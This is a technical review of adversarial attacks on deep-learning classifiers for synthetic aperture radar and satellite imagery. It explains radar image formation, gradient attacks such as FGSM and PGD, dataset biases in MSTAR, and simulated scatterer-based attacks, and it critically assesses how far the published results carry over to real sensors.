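# Adversarial robustness of deep networks in radar and remote sensing, from benchmarks to deployed sensors

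## What do radar and satellite-image classifiers do, and what is an adversarial example?

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines radar echoes gathered along the path of an aircraft or satellite into a fine-resolution image of the ground. It works at night and through cloud. People find SAR images hard to read, and when there are many images and little time, the work is done by automatic target recognition (ATR), software that assigns a class, such as a vehicle type, to an object in sensor data. Deep neural networks, which learn from labelled examples, now do this better than older statistical methods, but they share a weakness with the networks that classify photographs. Someone who knows how such a network computes its answer can work out a small change to the input that makes the answer wrong. An input altered in this way is usually called an adversarial example.

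Reported success rates are high. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) simulated metal reflectors on and around military vehicles. With four reflectors, their main classifier misclassified an average of 69.1% of the images it had previously got right, and with eight, 82.2%. In a 2026 revision, they write that "no validated end-to-end physical flight implementations exist in the literature". If so, nobody has published a test in which a radar flew past an altered object, formed its image in the usual way and passed it to a classifier that then gave the wrong answer. It is therefore unclear what these percentages imply for a working radar, and the answer depends largely on how a radar forms an image.

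### From echoes to an image

A radar's resolution depends on the length of its antenna relative to the wavelength. NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?* gives the example of a satellite operating at a wavelength of about 5 cm, which would need an antenna about 4,250 m long to resolve detail of 10 m. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) instead uses a short antenna to transmit from a succession of positions along the flight path, and a processor combines the echoes as though one long antenna had received them. *A Tutorial on Synthetic Aperture Radar* (Moreira, Prats-Iraola and colleagues, 2013) works through an airborne case with a 3 m antenna, a 3 cm wavelength and a target 5 km away. The synthetic aperture lets this radar separate points 1.5 m apart along the flight direction, rather than 50 m. That 1.5 m is half the antenna's length and stays the same at any distance.

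The platform sends out hundreds or thousands of identical pulses a second. Each is a chirp, meaning that its frequency changes steadily from start to end. Between pulses the antenna receives the echoes, and the receiver stores every sample as a complex number, which holds an amplitude (how strong the echo is) and a phase (where the wave is in its cycle). Phase is very sensitive to distance. The wave travels out and back, so a point that moves away by half a wavelength, about 1.5 cm for many airborne radars, shifts the phase by a whole cycle. The stored data form a grid, with echo delay along one axis and platform position along the other. Displayed without further processing, the grid does not resemble the scene.

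Focusing turns this grid into an image. The processor first correlates each pulse's echoes with the chirp that the radar sent, which compresses each long echo into a short spike and so gives the reflector's distance. The smallest separation it can resolve in this direction is c/2B, where c is the speed of light and B is the range of frequencies in the chirp. Lemeire and colleagues used 591 MHz, which gives about 25 cm. The processor then works along the flight direction. The distance to a fixed point shrinks as the platform approaches and grows as it leaves, so the phase of that point's echo follows a predictable curve. When the processor correlates the data with this curve, the echoes from that point reinforce each other and the rest mostly cancel. Each pixel in the resulting image is a complex number. The last step keeps the magnitude and discards the phase, which leaves a greyscale image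 for the classifier.

That last step matters for anyone who wants to fake a radar image. The processing is linear up to the complex image, so the complex image of two objects is the sum of their separate images, as long as the waves do not bounce between them. Magnitudes do not add in this way. Two echoes of strength 1 in the same pixel can give anything from 0 to 2, depending on their phases. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) adds the picture of a simulated scattering centre (a point-like part of an object that accounts for a strong return) to the picture of a vehicle, and justifies the addition by the linearity of the Fourier transform. But both pictures are magnitudes, so the sum is only an approximation where the new scatterer overlaps a bright part of the vehicle.

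Radar images have some peculiarities that photographs lack. A patch of grass the size of one resolution cell contains many small scatterers, whose echoes combine with effectively random phases, so neighbouring patches of the same field come out bright or dark. This graininess is called speckle. Averaging reduces it but blurs the image. A stronger transmitter does not reduce it, as Moreira and colleagues explain. Unlike true noise, speckle is reproduced by a second pass under identical conditions, as NASA points out. Shadow is the dark area behind a tall object or steep slope where the beam does not reach. Layover occurs because the radar sorts points by distance. The top of a mountain can be nearer to the sensor than its foot, which makes the mountain look as if it had fallen over towards the sensor, as the Alaska Satellite Facility describes it.

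The aspect angle is the direction from which the sensor views the object. It has two parts, azimuth (the bearing around the object) and incidence (on flat ground, the angle between the beam and the vertical). Only the side of a vehicle that faces the radar gives a strong return, so the image changes a lot with the aspect angle. An attacker on the ground usually does not choose the flight path, and an alteration that fools the classifier from one side may not fool it from another.

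### Why paint works on a camera and not on a radar

Much of the work on fooling cameras uses surface patterns, such as a printed sticker on a traffic sign, which do not carry over to radar. Natural Resources Canada's *Target Interaction and Image Appearance* groups the factors that control the brightness of a radar image into surface roughness on the scale of centimetres, the geometry of surface and viewpoint, and moisture and electrical properties. It does not list colour. X-band radars, the usual choice for fine detail, work at wavelengths of 2.4 to 3.8 cm, while a coat of paint is a fraction of a millimetre thick. Paint changes neither the shape of a steel panel nor its roughness at that scale, so the metal underneath reflects much as before. Repainting a green lorry white would therefore leave its radar image nearly the same, even though it would look different in a photograph.

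The exceptions are coatings made to absorb microwaves, which change the electrical properties of the surface, and anything that changes the geometry. The Alaska Satellite Facility notes that buildings and bridges often show up as bright spots because their angles act like corner reflectors, which are metal plates set at right angles that send radar energy back towards its source. An attacker who wants to change a radar image has to alter shapes or materials, or transmit a signal.

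Satellites also carry optical and multispectral instruments, such as those on Landsat and Sentinel-2, which record visible, near-infrared and short-wave infrared light. Networks use these images to map land cover or find objects, and ordinary computer vision methods apply to them with less adjustment. Some radars produce range profiles or micro-Doppler signatures instead of pictures. A range profile is a one-dimensional record of echo strength against distance along the line of sight. A micro-Doppler signature records the small frequency shifts that moving parts, such as rotor blades or a walker's legs, add to the echo over time. Attack research has concentrated on pictures. *Intelligent Radar Image Recognition Countermeasures*, a review by Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), lists fourteen attacks on two-dimensional radar images and four on range profiles.

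A classifier receives a cut-out with one object in it and returns a class. A detector receives a whole scene and must return a box, a class and a confidence score for each object, so it can fail in more ways. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026) tests an attack that subtracts a computed pattern from the pixels over each ship. On 100 test images, the attack raised the share of ships the detector missed from 4% to 41%, and false detections from 0.04 to about one per image. Detection papers usually report such damage as a fall in mean average precision, a score that reflects missed, false and misplaced boxes together. Here it fell from 97.9 to 37.2. These figures can't be compared directly with a classifier's error rate because they measure different things.

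### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write x for the image, y for its correct class, f for the network and δ for the change the attacker makes. The loss L is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class; the standard choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. Training adjusts the network to make the loss small. The attacker leaves the network alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large:

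maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The budget ε limits the size of the change, and the double bars stand for a measure of that size. Peng and colleagues describe the common measures: the largest change to any single pixel (the L∞ norm), the square root of the sum of the squared changes (L2), and the number of pixels altered (L0).

For photographs, the budget is meant to keep the change invisible. Radar researchers disagree about whether this purpose carries over to radar images. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *SRAW-Attack*, treat visible distortion as a defect of earlier attacks and warp the image slightly to avoid it. Lemeire and colleagues argue that visual subtlety matters less because people read SAR images poorly, and that a small ‖δ‖ does not guarantee an image that a radar could have produced. Their second point matters more for a deployed sensor, because a pattern of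 tiny pixel changes can satisfy the budget and still correspond to no arrangement of objects on the ground.

The method that takes the least computation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which uses a single step. The attacker computes whether slightly raising each pixel's value would increase or decrease the loss, then changes every pixel by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss: δ = ε · sign(∇L). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size α, recomputes the gradient after each one, and clips each pixel's total change to at most ε.

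An invented example with two pixels shows the difference. A network has to tell a tank from a truck, the picture shows a tank, and the pixels have the values 120 and 80. Let a and b be the changes to them, each limited to 2 grey levels, and let the network's score be

S = 4 − 1.5a + 0.5b − ab

where a positive score means "tank". The loss is ln(1 + e^(−S)), which rises as S falls. With no change S is 4 and the network gives "tank" a probability of 98%. At this starting point raising the first pixel lowers the score (the slope is −1.5) and raising the second increases it (the slope is 0.5). The single step therefore moves the first pixel up by 2 and the second down by 2, to 122 and 78. The score there is 4 − 3 − 1 + 4 = 4, precisely what it was before. Both slopes were right at the start, but the −ab term changed them along the way.

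PGD with steps of 1 first moves the pixels in the same direction, to 121 and 79, where S is 3. It then recomputes the slopes. The slope is −1.5 − b for the first pixel and 0.5 − a for the second. Both now equal −0.5, so raising either pixel lowers the score. The second step moves the pixels to 122 and 80, where S is 1. The third would move them to 123 and 81, but 123 exceeds the budget, so PGD clips it to 122. At 122 and 81, S is −0.5 and the network outputs "truck". The loss has risen from 0.02 to 0.97. A real image has thousands of pixels, and backpropagation, the procedure used to train the network, computes all the slopes at once.

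In practice the gap between the methods can be small. In the *SRAW-Attack* experiments, Zhang and colleagues ran both against eight networks trained on MSTAR, the usual public benchmark of military-vehicle images. FGSM succeeded on 69.75% of images on average and PGD on 72.95%, while their own warping attack reached 78.62%. On three of the eight networks PGD did worse than the single step. That is odd for a method that can correct its course, and it may mean that the step size or the number of steps did not suit those networks. An attack's success rate is only a lower bound on what the best attack within the budget could do. This bears on how researchers report robustness too. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on efficient hardware for SAR recognition, defines it as accuracy under PGD at a stated budget, so a badly tuned PGD would make a network look safer than it is. (The same maximisation also drives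 adversarial training, a defence in which the network learns from adversarial examples as the training procedure generates them.)

### What the attacker knows, and how to count successes

Computing the gradient requires the network's internal parameters, and an attack that uses them is called white-box. In the black-box setting, where the attacker doesn't have them, a common approach is to train a substitute network, build adversarial examples against it, and hope they also fool the target. The extent to which they do is called their transferability.

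The rate at which adversarial examples transfer from one network to another varies widely. With a limit of three simulated scatterers per image, Peng and colleagues fooled eight networks on an average of 87.2% of images in the white-box setting. Examples they built on one of those networks, VGG11, fooled the other seven on an average of 33.0%. But Lemeire and colleagues found that reflector layouts computed for AConvNet, a small network designed for SAR, fooled another network, AlexNet, on 76.9% of images, a higher rate than on AConvNet itself. All these networks were trained on the same benchmark. An attacker facing an operational system may have to guess at its training data as well as its design, and Lemeire and colleagues note that a mismatch between the attacker's training data and the system's may reduce transfer.

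The percentages quoted so far for classifiers are fooling rates, meaning the share of correctly classified inputs that the network misclassifies after the attack. Counting only these inputs excludes mistakes the network would have made anyway. Lemeire and colleagues compute this rate for each class and average over the classes. The *SRAW-Attack* paper uses the same formula but calls it "attack success rate". Peng and colleagues divide by all the images they tested, which would normally inflate the figure, but they tested only 1,000 images that all eight of their networks had classified correctly, so the two definitions agree. Those images are probably easier to classify than average, and perhaps harder to attack successfully.

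Accuracy under attack depends on both the fooling rate and the accuracy on clean images. A network that classifies 98% of clean images correctly and has a fooling rate of 70% has an accuracy under attack of 0.98 × 0.30, or about 29%, assuming that the attack does not correct any of its errors.

### Digital, simulated physical and measured physical attacks

The value of a fooling rate as evidence about a real sensor depends on where in the chain from scene to image the alteration was made. A digital attack changes stored pixels or signal samples directly. *SRAW-Attack* uses digital warping and says that realising it physically "remains challenging". The ship-detection attack is also digital, although its title includes the words "physically realizable". Zhang and colleagues describe a jamming signal that would weaken the ship's return in the right places, but they tested only subtraction from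 stored images. Cancelling part of an echo in a complex-valued image would also require control over the phase, which a greyscale image does not contain.

In a simulated physical attack, researchers model the alteration as a change to the scene or the echo and test it in a computer model. These simulations vary in detail. Peng and colleagues search over the parameters of a general formula for echoes, such as strength, position and length. Lemeire and colleagues calculate the echo that a reflector's plates would return at each aspect angle, then run it through a model of the radar's processing. Gao and colleagues say that three of the fourteen image attacks in their review take physical realisation into account, but only for a single image of a stationary target.

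In a measured physical attack, a real sensor records a scene or signal that was actually altered. The MSTAR images came from a real airborne radar, but in all the experiments on them described here, the alteration was calculated and added afterwards, so these attacks were not measured. Combining a real image with a calculated alteration can involve a large assumption that is easy to miss. MSTAR stores brightness on an arbitrary scale, so Lemeire and colleagues could not determine from the images how bright their reflectors should be next to a vehicle. They chose a strength at which a reflector viewed head-on peaked at half the average maximum brightness of the vehicles. Flying a radar over one reflector and one vehicle would measure that ratio.

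## What do attacks on standard datasets show?

Researchers can run digital attacks without a radar, using only a public dataset and a computer. Published results consistently show that an attacker with full access to a network trained on such a dataset can usually make it fail on most images. The implications for a real sensor depend on what counts as a "small" change in a radar image and on what the network learned from the dataset.

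### The first studies

Computer-vision researchers described adversarial examples in 2013. Czaja, Fendley and colleagues tested them on a satellite-image classifier in *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (2018). They were interested in attacks that would work on more than one image of the same place, since a satellite returns to it and the classifier may see it several times. Ordinary photographs rarely pose this difficulty. Their experiments were "purely digital", although they set up the problem with a physical attacker in mind. According to Xu and Ghamisi's *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (2022), altering a small patch of the image was enough to cause wrong predictions. The size of the patch matters because an attacker on the ground might control one roof or field but could not control every pixel in the image.

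*Adversarial Example in Remote Sensing Image Recognition* (2019) argued that the field was paying the problem too little attention. In *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026) credit that work with the first test of the standard gradient attacks on optical remote-sensing classifiers, and with finding that a fooled network tends to output a class that resembles the right one. Later studies extended the attacks to radar scenes and to hyperspectral images, which record hundreds of narrow wavelength bands. Xu and Ghamisi observed in 2022 that most of this research was still white-box.

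### Radar classifiers under attack

In *Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran six attacks against five networks on two radar datasets, MSTAR and OpenSARShip. OpenSARShip contains cut-outs of ships from Sentinel-1 radar satellite images, and they used three of its classes: bulk carriers, container ships and tankers. In one series of tests they set ε to 1/255, one grey level on the usual scale of 256. The table gives each network's accuracy before the attack and after 50 steps of PGD.

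| Network | MSTAR, clean (%) | MSTAR, PGD (%) | Ships, clean (%) | Ships, PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AConvNet | 98.93 | 26.31 | 83.25 | 52.86 |
| VGG11 | 98.27 | 7.26 | 79.61 | 31.00 |
| VGG16 | 99.01 | 8.62 | 79.22 | 22.40 |
| ResNet18 | 99.05 | 6.76 | 81.00 | 12.09 |
| ResNet101 | 97.07 | 27.67 | 82.32 | 11.24 |

If the attack corrects no errors, these figures correspond to fooling rates of about 71% to 93% on MSTAR and 37% to 86% on the ships. Three of the networks did worse on MSTAR than random guessing among ten classes. The single-step FGSM attack left ResNet101 with 50.76% accuracy on MSTAR, so testing with FGSM alone would have made the network look nearly twice as robust as it was.

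ResNet101 was the most robust network on MSTAR but the least robust on the ship images, so the results only partly support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that a network's architecture determines its robustness. AConvNet did well on both, and its MSTAR version has 0.39 million parameters, compared with ResNet101's 42.5 million. Chen and colleagues suspect that the larger networks overfit, learning chance features of a small training set.

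The warping attack of Zhang and colleagues moves pixels instead of changing their values. It divides the image into a 3 × 3 grid and uses the nine cell centres as control points. Shifting these points stretches the image smoothly, and the network's gradient determines which way to shift them. The centre point, which sits on the vehicle, may move only a little. The eight outer points may move further, because Zhang and colleagues believe the networks depend heavily on the background. The attack's success rate ranged from 70.59% on the ConvNeXt network to 85.94% on Swin-T. On LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference on which 0 means identical, the warped images scored 0.293, while those from eight rival attacks scored between 0.344 and 0.472.

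Su, Quan and Cai (2025), in *Optimal Adversarial Sample Generation Method in SAR ATR*, search for the best compromises between lowering accuracy and keeping the changes hard to see. On the radar datasets MSTAR and MiniSAR, their attack cut accuracy to 8.96% on average. At the compromise they recommend, accuracy fell only to 28.81%, with an LPIPS of 0.407. By that measure, their changes are more visible than those in the warped images, though the two groups may have prepared their images differently.

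### What a pixel budget means in a radar image

Two sets of PGD results on MSTAR seem to disagree. Zhang and colleagues report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 31.48 dB for their PGD examples, which corresponds to a typical change of about 7 grey levels out of 255. These examples fooled their ResNet on 79% of images. Chen and colleagues allowed a change of only one grey level, and their figures imply that PGD fooled ResNet18 on about 93% of images and ResNet101 on about 71%. Their ResNet18 was therefore fooled more often than Zhang's ResNet, despite a much smaller budget. The networks and training sets differ, and one of the attacks may have been badly tuned. The two groups may also have defined a grey level differently.

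Take a pixel with magnitude A before anyone converts it to a grey level g. If a programmer scales the image linearly, so that the brightest pixel becomes 255, then

g = 255 · A / A_max

and a change of one level is a relative change of 1/g. For dim grass at g = 5 that is 20% of the magnitude, or about 1.6 dB. For a bright corner of a vehicle at g = 200 it is half a per cent, or 0.04 dB. Another programmer may convert magnitudes to a logarithmic scale first, since radar returns vary so widely. If 255 levels cover 60 dB, one level is about 0.24 dB everywhere, a change of 2.7% for grass and vehicle alike. A third may clip the brightest returns at half the maximum before scaling linearly, and then the same physical change covers twice as many levels. All three could write ε = 1/255 in a paper.

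The choice of norm adds another ambiguity. Chen and colleagues also ran PGD with a limit of 0.3 on the L2 norm. Their MSTAR inputs have 96 × 96 pixels in two channels, or 18,432 numbers, so changing every number by 1/255 gives an L2 norm of √18,432 / 255, about 0.53. The L2 limit therefore allowed a smaller total change, yet the attack did more damage to all five networks, and ResNet18 dropped to 1.15%. Presumably the L2 limit let the attack concentrate on the few pixels that mattered most.

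A more basic problem is that only someone with access to the processing computer can set g. An attacker in the field can only alter the echo, and focusing spreads some of it into neighbouring pixels. Because overlapping echoes combine according to phase, an added reflector may brighten a pixel or darken it. At a wavelength of 3 cm, moving the reflector 7.5 mm along the line of sight can turn one effect into the other. A PGD pattern may raise one pixel by a level and lower the next, thousands of times over, so reproducing it would require millimetre-scale control everywhere at once.

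A budget of ε = 1/255 or 8/255 also doesn't correspond to any boundary that a radar engineer would recognise between small and large changes. In the textbook model of speckle, the standard deviation of the magnitude is 52% of its mean, so a field with an average grey level of 20 varies by about 10 levels from one pixel to the next. A second look from a sufficiently different angle would produce a new pattern of the same strength. Speckle is still not an attack, because random changes rarely line up with a network's weaknesses.

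Digital attacks are still useful for comparing networks that share the same scaled data. They also model an intruder who edits image files between the processor and the classifier, though the intruder could perhaps edit the classifier's output instead, which would be simpler.

### Fog and maps of change in optical images

In optical images, a stored pixel corresponds more closely to something in the scene, and some recent attacks replace the limit on pixel changes with an effect that could occur in nature. Zhuang and colleagues simulated fog with Perlin noise, a standard method for generating clouds and smoke in computer graphics. They mixed 60% fog with 40% original image, then adjusted the fog in 20 gradient steps until the classifier failed. They tested eight networks on UC Merced, a set of aerial photographs of 21 kinds of land use, and on the larger NWPU-RESISC45. White-box success averaged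 96.79% on UC Merced and 99.96% on NWPU-RESISC45, compared with 99.77% and 99.97% for ordinary PGD.

Unadjusted fog of the same density did far less harm, and most of the networks kept over 90% of their clean accuracy. The damage therefore comes mainly from the computed pattern within the fog. The published settings imply that this pattern can change a pixel of the final image by at most about 10 grey levels compared with unadjusted fog. The smoothing after each step spans less than a pixel, and a UC Merced pixel covers about 30 cm of ground, so real fog would have to follow the computed pattern at a scale of about a metre. Nobody can arrange that, so the attack is digital even though it models weather.

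The errors were again concentrated in certain classes. ResNet50 tended to output "golf course" and DenseNet201 "river", and every network tended to mistake chaparral, a kind of scrubland, for forest.

Zhuang and colleagues focus more on transferability. They built the fog on three networks and tested it on five others. On NWPU-RESISC45 it fooled them on 83.74% of images on average, against 76.25% for the best rival attack. On UC Merced the rates were 51.58% and 50.60%, a difference of about four images per network on a test set of 420. Plain fog would also have caused some of these errors, and the comparison favours the fog attack in one respect, because it replaces more than half of every pixel's value.

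Direct transfer can be much weaker. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026) attacked networks that compare two images of the same place from different dates and label each changed pixel with its old and new land cover, such as cropland and buildings. They tested six networks on four datasets with pixels from 10 cm to 30 m across. Their main score, an F-score, counts a changed pixel as correct only if the network gets both the change and the land cover right. PGD with ε = 2/255 on both images cut average scores from 61.5–76.0 to 8.0–11.3. They measure attack success as the relative fall in the F-score, not as a fooling rate. It averaged 88.11% on the network used to compute the perturbations and 4.43% when they passed the same perturbed images to a different network.

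The largest transfer, 26.59%, was between two networks that use the same encoder, the part that extracts features from the image. This may help explain the gap between the two papers. Zhuang and colleagues started all eight of their networks from pre-trained weights and computed the fog on three of them together. Yu and colleagues used one source network at a time and no known methods for improving transfer, and they warn against reading their low figure as protection against a black-box attacker.

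Their breakdown of the errors shows that the score for locating change, regardless of its type, fell by only 23% to 32%. On three of the four datasets, however, the network assigned the wrong land-cover transition to over 95% of the real changes it still detected. Such a map looks plausible because the marked areas are still roughly in the right places. Altering only the earlier image lowered the main score by 60% to 73%. Random noise within the same limit lowered it by at most 0.05%, and shifting the images by up to a pixel lowered it by about 1% to 3%, so natural disturbances of this size would not reveal the weakness.

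### What MSTAR contains

Most of the radar results above come from the MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) dataset. One airborne X-band sensor recorded the images at a resolution of one foot (about 30 cm). The usual ten classes are two tanks (T-62 and T-72), four armoured carriers (BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70), a howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. Researchers normally train on images taken at a depression angle (the beam's angle below the horizontal) of 17° and test on images taken at 15°, which correspond to incidence angles of 73° and 75° on flat ground.

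Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, count 3,671 training and 3,203 test images in the dataset, whereas Chen and colleagues used 2,747 and 2,425. The difference is probably due to variants of two vehicles. The BMP-2 and the T-72 are each available in three versions with different equipment, such as side skirts, and the smaller set seems to contain only one version of each. The other eight classes have no variants, and for these the test images appear to show the same vehicle as the training images, from an angle 2° lower.

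Networks soon reached near-perfect accuracy on this test. Chen and colleagues report that a network with a single convolutional layer reached 84.66% in 2014, a three-layer one 92.3% in 2015 and AConvNet 99.13% in 2016. Reported accuracy for later designs is as high as 99.92%. On 2,425 test images, raising accuracy from 99.13% to 99.88% reduces the number of errors from 21 to 3. Accuracy on MSTAR can hardly separate good networks from one another any more, which may be one reason researchers turned to robustness.

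A vehicle's bright points appear in roughly the same places in the training and test images, although interference between nearby points can change their brightness. A class with 299 images spread around the full circle has one about every 1.2° of azimuth, and turning a vehicle by that much moves a point 3.5 m from its centre by about 7 cm. Lowering the radar from 17° to 15° changes the distance to a point 2 m above the ground by about the same amount. Both shifts are about a quarter of a resolution cell. A network that had done little more than memorise the layout of each vehicle's bright points might well score above 90%.

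A random split increases the overlap. Zhang and colleagues divided their MSTAR images at random, three for training to one for testing, so about 94% of test images have at least one immediate neighbour in azimuth in the training set. Their eight networks scored between 96.22% and 99.65%, much like those trained on the usual split, although one would expect the extra overlap to raise accuracy. Scores on both splits are so close to 100% that they could not show much difference.

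The same overlap may exaggerate how fragile these networks are. Four of Zhang and colleagues' eight networks reached 100% on their training images. A network can reach that score using any pattern that separates the classes, including faint ones that a tiny change destroys, and relying on such patterns doesn't lower its score on near-duplicate test images. Training on several vehicles of each type, at several sites, might remove some of these patterns. It probably wouldn't remove the weakness altogether, because the optical networks trained on NWPU-RESISC45, which has nearly nine times as many images, failed just as completely under white-box attack.

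### Do the networks recognise the ground instead of the vehicle?

If each vehicle stood on its own patch of ground while the radar recorded it, a network could identify the class from the texture and brightness of the grass, a cue that would disappear once the vehicle moved. Zhang and colleagues cite analyses by Belloni et al. and Li et al., which found that clutter (the radar return from the ground around the vehicle) influences predictions and that biases in the data encourage networks to overfit it. Zhang and colleagues' own heatmaps show more of the network's attention on the background than on the vehicle, and their attack sets looser limits on changes to the background. The attack's success is only weak evidence that the network relies on the background, though, because loosening the limit on either region generally raised the success rate.

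Chen and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a network's output among the input pixels that contributed to it. In their examples, ordinary networks relied on background and shadow, while networks trained on adversarial examples relied more on the strong returns from the target. They show only a handful of images and point out that some misclassified images produce no visible anomaly in the resulting relevance maps. Counting shadow as background is also questionable, because its outline depends on the vehicle's height and shape.

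A more direct test is to delete the vehicle and its shadow from every image, train a network on what is left and measure its accuracy. In the test set of Chen and colleagues, the largest class has 274 of the 2,425 images, so always choosing that class would score 11.3%. Accuracy well above this would have to come from the ground or the sensor. Pasting vehicles onto each other's backgrounds would show how much a network trained on the intact images relies on the ground.

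Some indirect evidence suggests that the vehicles themselves carry most of the information. Camus and colleagues trained networks only on simulated images, varying the level and distribution of the clutter at random, and reached almost 88% accuracy on measured MSTAR images without training on MSTAR's ground. A network trained on MSTAR can still use the ground wherever that is easier. This may account for some of the gap of about 11 percentage points between 88% and the 99% reached by training on MSTAR, along with the shortcomings of the simulation.

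Because of this bias, MSTAR may overstate the danger of digital attacks, since an attack that works by disturbing the grass may lose its effect on a network that ignores grass. But an operational network trained on similarly narrow data might fail without any attack when a vehicle is parked on gravel.

### What other datasets could test

Measured vehicle datasets are scarce because there are so many combinations of conditions to measure. Camus and colleagues list the viewing angle, the radar's frequency and noise, the surroundings, the position of turrets and doors, and removable parts such as fuel tanks, and conclude that measuring enough combinations is infeasible in practice. SAMPLE, which pairs measured with simulated images, covers only azimuths from 10° to 80°. The table below lists alternatives, based on Chen and colleagues for OpenSARShip and on Huang and Hu (2026), *Survey on Remote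 Sensing Scene Classification*, for the rest. None of them contains military vehicles, but each allows a test that MSTAR does not.

| Dataset | Contents | Sensor | A test that MSTAR does not allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSARShip | 11,346 cut-outs, 17 ship types | Sentinel-1 radar, C-band | Whether an attack carries over to images from satellite passes that the attacker never used |
| BigEarthNet-MM | 590,326 patches, 19 labels | Sentinel-1 radar and Sentinel-2 optical | Whether a second sensor exposes an attack on the first |
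| EuroSAT | 27,000 images, 10 classes | Sentinel-2 multispectral | Whether an attack on the visible bands survives when the network also uses infrared |
| UC Merced | 2,100 images, 21 classes | Aerial colour photographs | Quick comparison of attacks on optical scenes |
| AID | 10,000 images, 30 classes | Aerial colour photographs | Attacks under varied imaging conditions |
| NWPU-RESISC45 | 31,500 images, 45 classes | Aerial colour photographs | Transfer between countries and regions |
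| MEET | 1.03 million images, 80 classes | Colour images at several zoom levels | Whether an attack survives a change of scale |

OpenSARShip is the closest substitute for MSTAR. Its cut-outs come from 41 separate Sentinel-1 images, so a researcher could keep whole images out of training so that no test ship shares its patch of sea with a training ship. The task is also harder, with clean accuracy near 80% even for three classes, which leaves room for real differences between networks to show. However, ships at Sentinel-1's resolution show far less structure than vehicles at MSTAR's 30 cm.

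An attacker who wanted to fool both of BigEarthNet-MM's sensors would have to simultaneously change how a place reflects microwaves and how it reflects sunlight. Huang and Hu consider UC Merced too small for deep learning, but researchers still use it, and Zhuang and colleagues needed pre-trained networks to work with it. For vehicle recognition, the most informative addition would be a dataset with several examples of each vehicle type, recorded on different ground and by more than one radar. Researchers could then build an attack using some of the vehicles and sites and measure its fooling rate on the others.

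## How are attacks modelled as objects placed in the scene?

Placing an object in the scene is the obvious way to change a radar echo, so researchers who simulate physical attacks choose objects instead of pixel values. They vary an object's position, size and orientation, use a formula to generate its image, and give the classifier that image combined with the vehicle's. Peng and colleagues credit Dang and colleagues with the first attack of this kind, in 2021, which fooled an older type of classifier on 42% of images in a two-class task. Later attacks use formulas that model more of the physics, though some model less than their names suggest.

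### The scattering centre model

The formula comes from research on recognising vehicles. Potter and Moses (1997), in *Attributed scattering centers for SAR ATR*, observed that isolated scattering centres, such as corners and flat plates, dominate the high-frequency echoes of man-made objects. A short list of these centres and their properties therefore describes a vehicle compactly. In the version that Peng and colleagues use, one scatterer seen at frequency f and angle φ returns

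E = A · (jf/f₀)^α · exp(−j4πf(x cos φ + y sin φ)/c) · sinc((2πf/c) · L sin(φ − φ₀)) · exp(−2πfγ sin φ)

where f₀ is the radar's centre frequency, c is the speed of light and sinc(u) means sin(u)/u. A is the strength of the return. The exponent α sets how the strength changes with frequency, and it depends on the shape: 1 for a three-plate corner reflector, 0 for a sphere. The next factor is the phase that builds up on the way to position (x, y) and back, which allows the processor to put the scatterer in the right place. The sinc factor describes a scatterer of length L, such as a straight edge, that shines brightly only when the radar views it side-on, at angle φ₀. Small scatterers have L = 0 instead and fade slowly with angle, at a rate set by γ. The echoes of several scatterers add, and an inverse Fourier transform turns the sum into an image.

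Some of these parameters, such as α, hardly matter for MSTAR. The radar's band is 0.59 GHz wide and centred on 9.6 GHz, so f/f₀ ranges only from 0.97 to 1.03. Changing α from 1 to −1 therefore alters the echo by about 6% at the edges of the band and not at all in the middle. Peng and colleagues found that their attack worked equally well for all five values of α. The "trihedral" and the "sphere" in such an attack produce almost the same bright dot.

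Length matters much more. Peng and colleagues allowed scatterers up to five pixels long, or about 1 m. According to the formula, a 1 m edge at this wavelength produces no return when the radar is 0.9° from side-on, and never more than 6% of its peak amplitude beyond 5°. An attack that relies on such an edge therefore works from almost only one direction.

### SMGAA: searching for the worst scatterers

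For each image, Peng and colleagues' Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Attack (SMGAA) starts with 100 random sets of one, two or three scatterers, placed on the vehicle or in its shadow. Because the imaging formula is differentiable, the attack can follow the gradient of the classifier's loss to adjust each scatterer's parameters, in steps of random size. It keeps any step that raises the loss, and keeps a step that lowers the loss half the time, which helps it escape local maxima. It stops when the classifier gives the correct class a probability below 10%, or after 90 steps.

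On average, one scatterer fooled the eight networks on 53.7% of images, two on 77.1%, and three, as already quoted, on 87.2%. With one scatterer, the rates ranged from 39.5% for MobileNetV2 to 67.3% for AlexNet. Misclassified images from any one class were mostly assigned to two to five other classes, and the pattern was similar across networks. Peng and colleagues suspect that this similarity comes from the vehicles themselves.

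The added scatterers also remain effective after processing that defeats many digital attacks. After a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, three scatterers still fooled the networks on 62.7% of images, while PGD's success rate fell from 53.8% to 7.6%. But Peng and colleagues had limited PGD's largest pixel change to the average pixel change that SMGAA caused, about 1.4 grey levels, and smoothing easily removes changes that small. A digital attack that concentrates its changes in larger patches still had a 77.0% success rate after the same filter. So whether an attack survives filtering probably depends more on the size and spread of its changes than on their physical origin.

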